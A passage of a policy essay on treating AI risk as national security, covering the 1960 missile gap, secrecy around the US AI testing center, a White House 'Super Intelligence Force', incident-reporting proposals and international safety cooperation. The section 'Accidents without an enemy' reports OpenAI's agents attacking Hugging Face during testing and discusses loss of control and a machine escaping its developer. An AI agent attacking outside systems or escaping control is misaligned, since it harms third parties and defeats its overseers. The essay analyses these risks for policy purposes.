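The missile gap of 1960 shows how a race can start from a mistaken estimate. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, US intelligence predicted that it could have as many as 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. Kennedy, then a senator, made the supposed Soviet lead an issue in his presidential campaign. Photographs from spy planes had given President Eisenhower reason to doubt that lead, but he kept them secret. By September 1961, intelligence analysts also had satellite photographs and put the Soviet total at only 10 to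 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Secrecy made the error harder to correct, and the Air Force benefited from high estimates because it wanted more missiles. Some AI companies similarly stand to gain from describing AI development as a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how thoroughly they adopted security language when the administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon wrote that policies favoring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security. The paper objects that this language makes choices with several reasonable answers seem like questions of national survival.

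Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Yet in 2025 President Trump claimed that the United States was "way ahead of everybody at AI", as Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reports. Both statements could be true, since a country that is ahead can still fall behind, but it has more time for testing if its lead is large.

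The missile gap was an overestimate, but Wohlstetter found that later US forecasts of Soviet deployments were mostly too low. The missile gap is therefore a reason to let people outside the responsible agencies see the evidence for warnings about a rival, rather than to dismiss every such warning.

### Secrecy and the testing center

CAISSI has become less open as the White House has taken more interest in it. The administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

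The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two anonymous former government officials who said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

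The hope of more prominence is reasonable, since the center's tests had little influence on the decisions about Mythos and Fable. The argument about money is weaker, because the White House can request more but Congress has to provide it, and appropriators will find it harder to judge an office whose work they can't read. Senator McMahon called for more nuclear weapons despite the secrecy around them, but he was already convinced of their value. Many members of Congress have yet to decide whether AI testing is useful.

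The administration has not publicly explained the silence, so it is unclear how far the security label caused it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that recent appointments present model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

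The appointments he means are to the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4. Clayton leads it, together with the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they answer to the president and his chief of staff, and that their stated purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence." Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* concludes that the choice of Clayton gives the group a strong national security dimension. It is not purely a security body, though, because the trade commission's chairman is a consumer protection official. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so its report is due around the beginning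 of February 2027.

### Accidents without an enemy

Security agencies exist to deal with adversaries, but some of the worst AI risks can arise without one. No foreign government or terrorist was involved when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack happened during OpenAI's own tests, so the pre-release review that Gottheimer and Lawler propose might not have prevented it. As MeriTalk describes the bill, the reviews would focus on what a model could help someone do rather than on whether its developer can control it.

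*High vs. Low AGI* argues that the public accepts abstract threats easily when it has no direct experience to contradict them. That seems to conflict with Wiener's view that people neglect dangers they can't picture. Both may be true, because a hostile country is a familiar danger even when its weapon is new, but a machine that escapes its developer is not. If so, presenting AI risk as a matter of national security will draw attention to AI mainly as a weapon that others could use.

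The security approach can also cover accidents. Hendrycks and his coauthors list loss of control as one of three threats, and the Super Intelligence Force is to examine how companies report AI breaches, hacks and other incidents. But officials may relax safety rules for programs they consider urgent. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI race has already led people to accept lower safety standards for military AI than engineers normally require of systems that can kill. The Pentagon similarly exempted missile defense from its usual testing rule to meet a 2004 deadline.

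### Between a safety office and a defense program

Governments can use some of the tools of national security without handing AI risk to the armed forces. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a law requiring developers to tell a government agency about incidents involving models they have released, so that the agency could act quickly to contain a threat. The proposal bases its rules on those for civil nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, where the government treats accidents as a serious danger whether or not an enemy caused them. The law would miss incidents like the Hugging Face attack unless it also covered models in testing.

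Britain's institute is another compromise. It is a civilian body without regulatory powers, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the American center to the Energy Department, which has secure facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. That could give the center's staff better equipment without putting them under the Pentagon, although the department also builds nuclear warheads.

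The threat reduction that the Pentagon paid for in the former Soviet Union relied on cooperation with a rival. In a similar program for AI, rival countries could share methods for testing models, preventing theft or detecting a loss of control. Each country would benefit if the other avoided an accident, even while they competed in other ways.

Sharing safety methods with a strong rival has an older precedent. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the coded locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. He could explain the purpose of the locks without revealing how to build a better bomb. AI safety methods may be harder to separate from capability, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

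Money would also matter less than it did in the 1990s. Russia needed help to pay for guards and for dismantling weapons, while China can afford its own AI safety research. A joint program would have to offer information or reciprocal inspection, and each government would have to believe that it learned at least as much as it revealed. Inspection would be harder than it was for missiles, which inspectors could watch being cut up, because a developer can copy a model and keep the copy somewhere else. It would be easiest to start with methods that are useful even if the other side cheats, such as tests for dangerous behavior that each country can run on its own models.
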